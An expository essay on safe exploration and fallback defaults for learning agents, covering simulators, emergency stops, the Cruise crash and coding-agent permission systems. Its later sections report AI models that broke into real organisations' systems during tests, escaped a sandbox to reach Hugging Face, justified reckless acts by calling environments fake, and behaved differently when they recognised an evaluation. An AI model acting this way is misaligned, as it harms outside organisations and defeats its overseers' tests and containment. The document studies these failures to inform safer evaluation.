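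Finally, the safe policy must actually be safe. Unlike SafeOpt's seed, it comes with records that can be checked, and Prinster and colleagues point out that the first step of the calibration checks them. If even the most cautious cap fails, however, the algorithm returns to the safe policy because it has nothing else to run. The agent then keeps using that policy even though the user has learned that the evidence doesn't support the certificate.

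### What "it has worked so far" certifies

A policy's failure rate depends partly on the situations it is used in. Suppose a delivery robot has fallen on five of its 10,000 trips, or one in 2,000. All five falls happened on wet floors, which it crossed on only ten trips. If the roof starts to leak and a fifth of all trips cross wet floors, the robot will fall on one trip in ten.

The robot's policy hasn't changed, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and reweighting the old records gives the old failure rate. The records were accurate, but that rate was an average over mostly dry floors. To work out the new rate, somebody would have to know that wet floors matter, have records of enough trips on them to estimate the risk, and notice that wet floors had become more common.

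Even this calculation is impossible for a situation that is missing from the record. If the robot meets ice on one trip in 100,000, there is a 90 percent chance that 10,000 trips include no ice. Ten thousand successful trips without ice aren't evidence about what will happen when the robot reaches it, unless there is reason to think that ice is like something the robot has already crossed.

Choosing a baseline from among survivors can make its record look even better. Suppose 1,000 companies each run a policy with a 5 percent chance of ruin every year. After 20 years, about 360 of them will have survived. Anyone who picks a baseline from this group will see two decades of success, but the policy will still carry a 5 percent chance of ruin every year. Prinster and colleagues correct for the same selection bias when they choose a cap, but their correction doesn't cover how the user obtained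 the safe policy.

Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a stationary environment. If the distribution of contexts shifts, they write, the user may have to recalibrate or tolerate some gap between the promised risk and the actual risk. They suggest statistical monitoring to detect such shifts.

They argue for accepting the assumption because the agent knows exactly how its own choices differ from those of the safe policy, even though it can't know how the world will respond to an action. In a stable environment, this is the only difference between the past and the future, and the agent can correct for it without a model of the world. They also argue that an average over a population is what matters when someone decides whether to deploy a policy at all. They describe the common alternative as training a system, deploying it and repairing it after it has done harm.

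They add that the requirement for a safe policy is easier to meet than it looks. Any existing policy will do if the user accepts its risk, and a user who knows little can set a loose tolerance. The strength of the guarantee is then limited by what the user knows.

This argument works well for replacing a policy that would otherwise keep running in the same place. If the roof leaks, the old robot also falls more often, so keeping it wouldn't have avoided the problem. Monitoring also works well if the first few falls do little harm, because they provide data for recalibration. The argument is much weaker for an agent whose purpose is to do things the baseline never did, since such an agent is meant to enter situations outside the baseline's record. If its first error in a new situation is irreversible, monitoring can only detect the change after the harm has happened.

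## Simulators and test environments as a source of safe policies

An agent can make mistakes in a simulator without hurting anyone. An engineer can crash a simulated car ten thousand times before she puts the policy into a real one. She can also drive it on ice as often as she likes, so the record needn't lack rare situations, as the delivery robot's record lacked ice. But the record then comes from the simulator, which may respond to an action differently from the real system. This difference is called the sim-to-real gap. Conformal policy control can't correct for it, because the method assumes the world stays the same. A certificate from a simulator applies to the real system only if somebody can limit the gap.

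### From a simulator to a seed

Suppose that action a in state s leads to the next state f(s, a), apart from random noise, while the simulator predicts μ₀(s, a). Let u(s, a) be a limit on the simulator's error there. The models that agree with the simulator to within u form the set

F₀ = {f̃ : |f̃(s, a) − μ₀(s, a)| ≤ u(s, a) for every s and a}

The engineer trains a policy that is safe in every model in F₀. If the real system is one of these models, the policy is safe there too. She can check the policy against the models by computation, at least approximately, without running it on the real system. However, the simulator provides no evidence that the real system is one of these models.

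For example, suppose a warehouse robot drives towards the edge of a loading dock 11.2 metres away. In the simulator, it moves exactly 1 metre per step, and the engineer trusts this to within u = 0.1 metres. In every model within this margin, the robot travels between 9 and 11 metres in ten steps, so stopping after ten steps is safe. If the real robot moves 1.15 metres per step, it travels 11.5 metres and falls off. The engineer derived the policy correctly from u, but set u too small.

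The errors also add up, so after 100 steps the robot's position is uncertain by 10 metres in either direction, unless it can measure where it is and correct itself. A larger u protects against more surprises, but if u is too large, no useful policy is safe in every model, and there may be no safe policy at all.

Engineers can estimate u by comparing the simulator with the real system, but each comparison covers only one state and one action. The bound u must hold for every state and action, including those too dangerous to try. To extend their estimate to untested cases, engineers must assume that the simulator's error changes slowly between similar states, much as SafeOpt assumes a Lipschitz constant.

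### SOOPER

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, an algorithm that uses a cautious policy, called a policy prior, as a fallback while an agent learns a better policy on the real system. The policy prior comes from a simulator or from recorded data.

Every step has a reward and a cost, discounted by a factor γ for each step into the future. A policy is safe if its expected total discounted cost is at most a budget d. The agent learns in episodes, each starting from a new initial state.

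After each episode, the agent fits an estimate μ_n of the dynamics and an uncertainty σ_n to all its data so far. The set F_n of plausible models contains those that lie within a multiple of σ_n of μ_n and belonged to every earlier set, starting from F₀. Like SafeOpt's intervals, this set can only shrink. The theory assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics never fall outside it. It also assumes Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, reward and cost, and a known limit on how irregular the dynamics are, as measured by a kernel.

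SOOPER's safe starting point comes from Assumption 4, which gives the agent a policy prior π̂ that stays within the budget in every model in F₀ when it starts from the usual initial states. The assumption also requires, for every state, that the prior's expected cost under the true dynamics be no higher than a comparison policy's. SOOPER doesn't construct the prior, so another method has to supply it.

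Under Assumption 4, the prior also varies its actions at random, following a bell curve cut off at the limits of the action range, so it has some probability, however small, of choosing an action from any part of the range. A limit on expected cost allows this, but an absolute ban on a certain kind of action would not.

### The running cost check

In each step, the exploring policy π_n proposes an action a_t. SOOPER then computes

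Φ = c_(<t) + γᵗ Q(s_t, a_t)

where c_(<t) is the discounted cost so far in the episode. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost from now on if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the prior. If Φ is below d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior chooses the action instead.

Ideally, Q would be the highest expected cost under any plausible model, but finding the model that gives this cost is intractable. Wendl and colleagues instead use the single estimate μ_n and add a penalty λ‖σ_n‖ to the cost of every step. They prove that the resulting Q is at least as high as the worst-case expected cost.

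Suppose the budget is 5, the agent has already used 2, and γᵗ is 0.9. For a familiar action, the model predicts a further cost of 1.5, and the uncertainty penalties add 1. Φ is then 2 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 4.25, so the agent takes the action. For an unfamiliar action with the same predicted cost, the penalties add 2.5 and Φ is 5.6, so the prior takes over. If later data reduce the second action's penalties to 1.5, Φ falls to 4.7 and the agent may try it.

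The check works because the agent takes an exploratory action only if the prior could take over on the next step and finish within the budget. The agent can therefore visit states the prior would have avoided, and the method doesn't need an emergency stop that works everywhere. Theorem 1 states that, under all the assumptions, every episode's policy satisfies the cost limit with probability at least 1 − δ.

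The theorem requires a large penalty. If γ = 0.99, the state has four dimensions, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the confidence multiplier is 2, and the largest cost and the kernel's maximum are both 1, the formula gives λ = 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 in the predicted next state would then add almost 6 to the cost of a single step. With penalties this large, the agent would need an extremely accurate model before it could explore at all.

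Like Lindner and colleagues' certificate, the guarantee concerns an expected total, so it can allow an occasional crash. Wendl and colleagues leave to future work constraints that must hold with high probability in specific states.

### Learning to need the prior less

SOOPER trains the exploring policy inside the agent's learned model of the world, where violations do no real harm. A simulated run ends as soon as the check would hand control to the prior, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there. If the prior would earn 40 and another permitted route would earn 70, the agent learns to take that route. Ending runs this way builds the safety constraint into the simulation, so ordinary reinforcement learning can solve the planning problem.

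The agent also earns a bonus for visiting states where its model is uncertain. Like SafeOpt's expanders, these states may provide data showing that other policies are safe.

Theorem 2 limits the cumulative regret, the total reward the agent loses over N episodes compared with the best safe policy:

R(N) ≤ O(Γ^(7/2) √N)

Here Γ measures how much could be learned about the dynamics from the data. If Γ's growth were negligible, going from 100 to 10,000 episodes would multiply the bound on total regret by 10, so the bound on average regret per episode would fall to a tenth. Some earlier methods first explore without regard to reward and guarantee only that the final policy is good, whereas this bound also covers the reward lost during learning.

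SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the best setting it can reach from its seed, while SOOPER's theorem guarantees convergence to the best safe policy overall. The stronger guarantee requires stronger assumptions about the world, the policy prior and the ability to reset after every episode.

### From altered physics to a real race car

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks. They trained each prior under altered dynamics, then let the agent continue learning under the original ones, which stood in for the real world. They compared SOOPER with three other algorithms that started from the same priors, and estimated each policy's reward and cost from 128 runs. SOOPER's highest recorded cost during training stayed within the limit on all five tasks. Its final performance matched or exceeded that of every other algorithm that also stayed within the limit.

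In another experiment, the researchers collected 2 million transitions from a navigation task and trained a cautious prior policy on them without further contact with the environment. SOOPER then improved on this policy while staying within the cost limit, and it outperformed the other algorithms. SOOPER also learned to swing up a pendulum on a cart from small greyscale images instead of exact positions.

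The most relevant test used a real remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in the steering and the motion-capture system made the car's movements hard to predict. The prior came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five training runs with different random seeds, the final policies earned about twice the prior's reward, and the measured costs stayed within the limit throughout.

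This is good evidence that a simulator can supply a useful starting policy for a real machine, but weaker evidence for the guarantee. The algorithm in the experiments uses the disagreement among an ensemble of neural networks as σ_n, so whether the true dynamics stay within the plausible set is an empirical question. Nobody could compare the car with its simulator in every state and under every command, either. The results show that this prior was cautious enough for this car and track, but they don't establish a value of u that would be reliable elsewhere.

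Wendl and colleagues also assume that learning happens in episodes with resets, which excludes irreversible errors. This assumption is reasonable for their car, because a researcher can put it back at the start and hitting a tyre seldom matters. They describe learning from a single trajectory without resets as an open problem.

### Transfer without further learning

A simpler plan is to train a policy in simulation and leave it unchanged afterwards. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does this and can also produce the kind of cautious policy that SOOPER needs.

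SPiDR builds on domain randomization, which trains a policy across many versions of a simulator that differ in properties such as friction or mass. The usual version limits unsafe behavior on average across these simulators. The resulting policy can still be unsafe in the real world, even if every simulator is close to reality.

Suppose a rule allows an agent to enter an unsafe state at most 55 percent of the time. In every simulator, action 1 leads there 55 percent of the time and action 2 leads there 50 percent of the time, but the true figures are 60 and 55 percent. The unsafe state also gives a reward, so training selects action 1, which passes every simulated test but breaks the rule in reality. An arbitrarily small gap between simulation and reality can cause the same failure, although the violation is then also small.

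To allow for the gap, As and colleagues bound the real cost of a policy:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γ L_C / (1 − γ)) × average distance

L_C limits how fast the expected future cost changes from one state to another. The distance measures how far the simulated next states lie from the real ones, averaged over the situations the policy meets in simulation. If the simulated cost is 4, γ = 0.9, L_C = 2 and the distance is 0.2, the real cost is at most 4 + 3.6 = 7.6. With γ = 0.99, which gives distant costs more weight, the bound rises to 43.6 even though the simulator error and the other values are unchanged.

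SPiDR's main theorem is that an agent will be safe in reality if it stays within its cost budget in simulation after the largest possible distance between the simulated and real dynamics is added to the cost at every step. Computing this distance would require data from the real system, so the algorithm instead runs several simulators from the same state and action and measures how much their predicted next states vary. It multiplies this variance by a constant and adds it to the cost. The predictions are mostly similar on a straight stretch of floor but diverge in a fast turn, where friction matters, so the policy learns to slow down.

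Agreement among simulators doesn't show that they are accurate. If every version of a drone simulator omits the wind, their predictions will agree closely for a flight that the wind would ruin. Two assumptions made by As and colleagues exclude such cases. The first, which they call a "mild sim-to-real gap", is that reality lies within a distance ε of the average simulator. The second is that the simulators' predictions always vary by at least some minimum amount. Under these assumptions, the variance gives a high-probability bound on the true distance, but the bound includes a term proportional to ε. Running more simulators reduces the other errors but not the term in ε.

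As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a race car and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, with five trials per policy for the car and ten for the robot. SPiDR stayed within the cost limit on both machines, while ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality. SPiDR's cautious policy also drove the car better, because the policy trained with ordinary domain randomization often overshot its target. With SPiDR, the four-legged robot completed all its trials without falling, compared with 12 percent for a competing method at its default settings.

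These trials support the claim that SPiDR's penalty makes policies more cautious where caution is useful. But with ten trials and no falls, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

### A guide for a later learner

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) address a different problem, which is that the agent's task may be unknown during simulator training. They train a policy called the guide in a controlled environment, such as a laboratory or simulator. The guide receives information about safety costs but none about the eventual task, and it earns a bonus for moving to states far from its current one. It may break safety limits during this training.

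Once the real task is known, the guide collects the first data on the real system. A second policy, the student, learns from these data and by imitating the guide. In one version, the guide's share of control declines steadily, and in another, the guide takes over when the student behaves unsafely. One guide can serve several students with different tasks. Yang and colleagues report that their method solved new tasks faster than learning from scratch or adapting an existing policy, without violating the safety constraints. Those constraints apply to whole episodes, so a few unsafe actions are allowed.

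Their safety theorem has no u, because it assumes the controlled environment reproduces the real safety costs exactly. A mapping assigns every real state to a state in the controlled environment. If two real states map to the same controlled state, every action must have the same expected future cost in both, whatever policy the agent follows. A policy that is safe in the controlled environment is then safe in reality, as long as the real cost limit is no stricter than the limit in the controlled environment.

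The assumption can be reasonable when the real task adds only details that don't affect safety. For example, an agent can learn to avoid a threat from its own position and the threat's, and the location of its goal can change later. The assumption fails if the mapping leaves out something dangerous. If the laboratory represents wet and dry floors as the same state, a guide that learned on dry floors is certified as safe on both.

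### Simulators for agents that use computers

Developers also train and test language-model agents in artificial environments, which may contain a copy of a website, a fictional company's network or an inbox of invented messages. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes tests in which a second language model simulated the result of every tool the agent used.

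Nobody has a bound u for such an environment. The bound would have to limit the difference between a simulated colleague and a real one for every message the agent might send, and it's unclear how to measure that difference. Small differences can also have large effects, since one wrong character in an address can send a file to a stranger instead of a test account.

A language model may find clues that it is in a test and act on them, which is usually not a concern with a robot's policy in a simulator. The sim-to-real gap then includes a change in the agent's own behaviour, which neither SOOPER nor SPiDR accounts for. Even a nearly perfect copy of a company's network would provide little assurance if one small clue changed how the agent behaved in it.

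Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in an evaluation. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert misbehaviour and that its absence increased it. They therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement after safety training came from the models recognising the tests.

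Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, but it recognised 900 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason. Only the other 100 are evidence about deployment, and they are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent, rather than 0.3 percent. The developer usually can't tell which 100 they were. If the model recognised all 1,000, the tests may provide no evidence about how it acts when it thinks it isn't being tested.

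### When the test was connected to the real internet

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) discloses cases in which this had serious consequences. The models had to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional network, and were told they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

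Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. In the most serious one, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. A later search found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up and wrote that the models had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. In September, it published a fuller assessment and withdrew part of this explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic now found that some models had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task.

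The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers re-ran parts of its record with clearer signs that the systems were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that its target was real, but it carried on in most re-runs from that point. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it.

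Anthropic suggests that because many of Claude's training environments are artificial, its models may lean towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by pointing out that the website or application was fake. The model was right that it was fake, but a policy that learns to act recklessly in simulations is dangerous if it can't reliably tell when it is in the real world. Anthropic found no single cause, and the behaviour became less common as Mythos 5's training went on.

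Researchers then recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and ran each of several models 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of its runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were correct. Anthropic therefore can't tell how often they would do the same on a real network. The figures may also be too high because the automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour.

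In the research by Apollo and OpenAI, models behaved better when they recognised a test, but in Anthropic's recreation, recognising one seems to have made harmful actions more likely. A developer who doesn't know which effect is stronger can't correct a test result by adding a safety margin.

### Why developers still rely on tests

The incidents also show that a test needs its own safe starting point. Developers often run cybersecurity tests without the released product's safeguards to find out what the model can do unaided. As Anthropic acknowledges, this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. Containment has the same role here as the seed in SafeOpt, so if it is faulty, even the first trial can do harm.

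Even a correctly configured test environment may not contain a model. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment and had then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some tests deliberately allow internet access, which makes them more realistic but less safe. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one such test.

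Developers still have good reasons to run such tests. Nobody knows exactly what a new model can do before its release, and without tests, developers would discover dangerous abilities only after the public had access to them. Anthropic also uses the results to design safeguards. Outside testers contribute independent judgment and environments that the developer would not have built.

Tests can also distinguish between models, even if they can't predict exactly how often each will fail in deployment. Anthropic deliberately trained one version of Claude Opus 4.8 in flawed environments that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, this version carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight production models did. Mythos 5, which caused the incident that worried Anthropic most, also stood out in a recreation of it. But Anthropic built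 these tests after the incidents. Its earlier audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution.

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests after finding the problem and has since resumed them with new precautions. It now asks outside testers to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation and to check that each task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the environment. Before the main runs, testers should have the model look for weaknesses in the environment, under close supervision and without internet access. Real-time monitoring should end any run that goes outside its permitted scope. Anthropic has added impossible, misconfigured tasks to its own pre-release tests and agreed to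 an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

These measures reduce the risk from known failures, but they don't supply a bound u. Anthropic says that building tests that reliably reveal every failure before deployment is an unsolved problem, and expects it to become harder as models get better at recognising evaluations. It therefore treats the tests as one of several layers of protection.

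Another change is that testers should now tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody leaves a connection open by mistake, whereas the claim of no access would then be false and make real systems look simulated. When researchers re-ran parts of Opus 4.7's record, the model acted against the real target in about 69 percent of cases. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23 percent, mostly actions that only read information, and an explicit instruction to stay out reduced it to zero.

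## Human-approved defaults: stopping, doing nothing and staying within permissions

A default is an action, a state or a set of permissions that people have approved in advance for an agent to use when in doubt. An instruction to stay off the internet, for example, doesn't require a simulator, because the agent only has to comply. Defaults usually rely on human judgment, whereas baseline policies rely on a track record and simulators rely on a bound on their error.

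What people claim when they approve a default depends on its kind:

| Default | Example | What approval claims |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state | A saw with its power off | The machine does no harm in this state, however long it stays there, and can reach it safely from wherever it is |
| Null action | A heating controller that leaves the valve alone for this step | Nothing bad will happen during this step if the agent doesn't intervene |
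| Permission set | A coding agent that may read files but must ask before running commands | Every listed action is acceptable in every situation, and after any other listed action |

People who approve a default as safe often check only part of that claim. A saw obviously can't cut anyone while its blade is still, but the blade keeps spinning for a while after the power goes off. Checking permissions one at a time leaves a similar gap. Reading a confidential file and opening a web page may each be harmless, but an agent allowed to do both can send the file's contents to a stranger by putting them in the page's address.

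### An emergency stop that always works

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) build their method in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* on an emergency stop. Each action a in state s has an unknown safety cost g(s, a) between 0 and 1. At every step h, including during training, the cost must not exceed a limit b_h, which the agent learns only when it reaches that step.

The changing limit lets one formula cover several kinds of safety rule. Suppose the total undiscounted cost of an episode may not exceed 1. Once the agent has accumulated a cost of 0.7, the limit for the next step is 0.3. If every available action then has a cost of 0.5, the agent has no safe option left, even though it hasn't broken the rule yet.

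The algorithm, MASE, tries to predict this. It keeps an estimate μ(s, a) of each cost and an error margin Γ(s, a), and the margins must hold simultaneously for all states and actions with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent may take an action only if μ + Γ is within the limit, so a large margin can rule out an action whose estimated cost is within the limit, as in SOOPER's cost check.

If no action passes, the agent uses the emergency stop â, which satisfies

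P(s₁ | s, â) = 1 for every state s

where s₁ is the initial state. Wherever the agent is, the stop returns it to the start with certainty and in a single step.

MASE also teaches the agent to need the stop less often. The action that led to the dead end receives a reward of −c divided by the smallest margin Γ among the actions available there. With c = 1, a margin of 0.5 gives a penalty of 2, and a margin of 0.1 gives a penalty of 10. The penalty is larger for the smaller margin because the agent has better grounds for thinking no safe action existed. The algorithm recalculates old penalties as the margins shrink, so early stops that came from ignorance don't distort what the agent learns later.

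In tests on a grid world and on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, MASE earned more reward than competing methods and never broke a safety constraint. The stop was guaranteed to work because a simulator can restore the initial state at any moment. The tests therefore show that the agent used the stop in time, but not that a physical machine would have one.

Wendl and colleagues, who developed SOOPER, object that such a stop can "effectively 'stop time' at any state". In MASE's model, the stop puts the car that is ten metres from a wall and moving at 100 km/h back where it started. A real car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 48 metres to stop, so it would have had to start braking 38 metres earlier. To know when to brake, the agent needs a model of how the car slows down on this road with these tyres, and the emergency stop was supposed to keep the agent safe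 without such knowledge.

Wachi and colleagues say the assumption is natural in safety-critical work because letting people intervene is usually better than risking a violation. They concede that intervention is expensive in hazardous places and that an agent there would have to learn to return by itself, which they leave to future work. This problem applies to one of their motivating examples, a Mars rover, because nobody is there to carry it back to its starting point.

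### Machines that can't simply stop

A warehouse robot on a level floor has a safe state nearby, because if its motors stop, it rolls a short distance and stays there. An aircraft in flight has no safe state nearby, and neither did the novice's helicopter at fifty metres. Suppose an airliner glides 15 metres forward for every metre of height it loses. If its engines fail at 10,000 metres, it can reach landing places up to 150 kilometres away in still air. At 300 metres, it can reach only those within 4.5 kilometres. Its only safe state is on the ground, and it has to land to reach it, so a certificate for "stop" would have to cover the whole approach.

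Software agents also differ in whether they can stop safely. If an agent that transfers money stops after debiting one account and before crediting the other, the money is missing. Programmers solve this problem with transactions, which cancel both steps unless both succeed. An agent that edits a copy of a program under version control, which stores every earlier version, can likewise stop at almost any point. Engineers can thus build a safe state where none existed, but only for effects that remain inside the system, not for an email that has already reached a customer.

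Whether a state is safe can also depend on where the machine is. A stationary car is safe in a parking space but not on a railway crossing. Manufacturers of self-driving cars therefore need a default that moves the car somewhere safer after a problem, although moving it also carries risk.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi also hit her, then began another manoeuvre with her underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (about six metres) and stopped with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

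The further manoeuvre was a safety measure. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) examines the findings of an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The investigators concluded that the car was trying to reach a "Minimal Risk Condition", the industry's term for a state meant to keep risk low when a self-driving car can't continue its trip. They attributed the dragging to the car's failure to detect the pedestrian beneath it.

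The default suited a car that had been in a collision, was blocking traffic and had nobody near its wheels, because pulling over then reduces the risk of another crash. But a woman was lying under this car, and any movement could injure her further. Being parked at the roadside would have been a good end state. The default failed because approving it also meant approving the drive to the roadside, which was unsafe with a person under the car.

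The default also depended on the same software that had just failed. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, the car lost track of the pedestrian after the first vehicle hit her. When it began to reposition itself, its program didn't account for having just run over what was presumably a person. One of its cameras partly showed her legs, but the program didn't recognise them. A fallback gives little protection if it needs correct information from the system whose error made it necessary.

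Waiting for a remote operator to confirm that it was safe to move would have prevented the dragging. Cruise had remote assistants, but the car moved almost instantly, before they could assess the scene. Waiting would be worse than moving, though, for a car stopped on a railway crossing with a train approaching. Neither waiting nor moving is safe everywhere, and choosing between them requires recognising the situation, which this car couldn't do.

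The aftermath also shows that a bad default can stay in place after evidence against it exists, because people can't withdraw their approval until somebody tells them what the default did. The remote assistants, who worked for a contractor, seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. The company then failed to disclose the dragging proactively.

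### When doing nothing is the default

Researchers who study side effects want an agent to pursue its task without causing unrelated damage. They penalise it for making the world worse than it would be if the agent did nothing, which is a natural baseline.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures damage by how hard it becomes to reach other states. Let N be the number of steps that policy π takes to get from state s̃ to state s. The reachability of s from s̃ is

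R(s̃; s) = max_π E[γᴺ]

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9 and the best route always takes three steps, the reachability is 0.729. If the agent blocks that route and the next best takes five, it falls to 0.59, and if no route remains, it is 0. When γ approaches 1, the length of the route stops mattering and the formula gives the highest probability of ever arriving. An agent that burns a letter makes every state with an intact letter unreachable, so it pays a penalty for all of them.

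The penalty depends on the baseline. If the designer compares the world with its starting state, the agent is also penalized when the letter's owner burns it herself, so it has a reason to stop her. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted removes that incentive, because the owner burns her letter in both worlds.

Suppose an agent's task is to save a letter from a fire. Without the agent, the letter would have burned. If the penalty counts every difference from that outcome, an agent that has already collected its reward can reduce the penalty by throwing the letter back into the fire. A stepwise baseline avoids this by comparing the agent's current action with what would happen if it skipped only that action. Since the letter is already safe by then, burning it counts as damage.

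A car on a bend is a harder test. Suppose it travels at 20 metres per second round a bend with a radius of 100 metres, and the null action lets the wheels straighten. Taking the null action for one step of a tenth of a second is safe, because the car drifts only about 2 centimetres from its line and the agent can easily correct that. If the agent takes it for seven steps in a row, the car drifts about 85 centimetres within 0.65 seconds and is leaving a normal lane.

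This also undermines the comparison. In the world where the agent never acted, the car is still parked at home, so a crash counts as serious damage. That baseline is sensible for measuring damage but useless as a fallback, because an agent halfway round a bend can't return to the garage by letting go of the wheel. If a stepwise baseline covers only the next tenth of a second, letting go seems harmless. If it covers several seconds without further steering, it includes a crash. An agent that brakes so violently that it smashes a load of glass is then not penalised for the glass, because the crash would have smashed it too.

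What counts as doing nothing also depends on how the agent sends commands. If it sets the steering angle at every step, sending no command may straighten the wheels. If it sends changes to the angle, sending no command leaves the wheels at their current angle, which is right in the middle of a bend but wrong at its end. A designer could choose "stay in the lane" as the default, but that is a driving policy and needs the same kind of evidence as any other baseline policy.

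### How coding agents get their permissions

Permission sets are the usual default for agents that use computers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs shell commands, which can do almost anything the user can do on the machine. By default, it originally asked the user before every file write and shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Neither could happen without the user's consent, but the user couldn't start a long task and walk away.

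Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* compares several ways users could reduce the interruptions. They could write an allowlist of commands the agent can run without asking. They could also put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its tools can reach. A sandbox is safe, but somebody has to configure it for each new capability, and a task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Finally, users could switch off the prompts, which offers no protection.

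Allowlists can permit far more than they seem to. A user who lets an agent run Python without asking has approved every Python program the agent might write, including ones that delete files, send data or start other programs. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

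In August 2026, Anthropic made a different arrangement, auto mode, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It handles each action as follows:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without a check.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because version control lets the user review them.
3. A classifier, which is itself a language model, judges everything else before it runs. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into consent.
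4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program asks the user, and if nobody is there to ask, it ends the session.

The classifier has more than twenty rules for what to block, including mass deletion of stored data, disabling logs and sending internal data outside. Auto mode also suspends allow-rules that would let arbitrary programs bypass the classifier.

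Much of this design sorts actions by whether somebody can undo them. The agent may rewrite a source file without asking because the old version still exists, but it may not overwrite the project's shared history. The last step falls back on a safe state, which assumes that a half-finished session does no harm. That is usually right for an agent editing text, but it may not be for one halfway through moving a database.

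### What an approval is worth

A permission prompt protects the user only if she notices when a command is dangerous. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of prompts, and the August announcement reports 97 percent. These rates alone are weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are safe and a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve most of them too. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests they examine plans more closely, although they may reject a plan for many reasons other than danger.

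Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

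Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that users approve 97 percent of the safe ones. If they catch 13.6 percent of the dangerous ones, about one in 1,120 approved commands is still dangerous. If they catch 5 percent, about one in 1,020 is. Approval barely changes the odds that a command is dangerous, even though a person is on record as having consented to it.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers also missed all but 6 of the 116 commands it let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total only to 943.

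The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and Anthropic was testing its own product, so the exact figures may not hold in ordinary use. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode and may choose it according to the work they are doing, so differences in the work may explain some of the gap.

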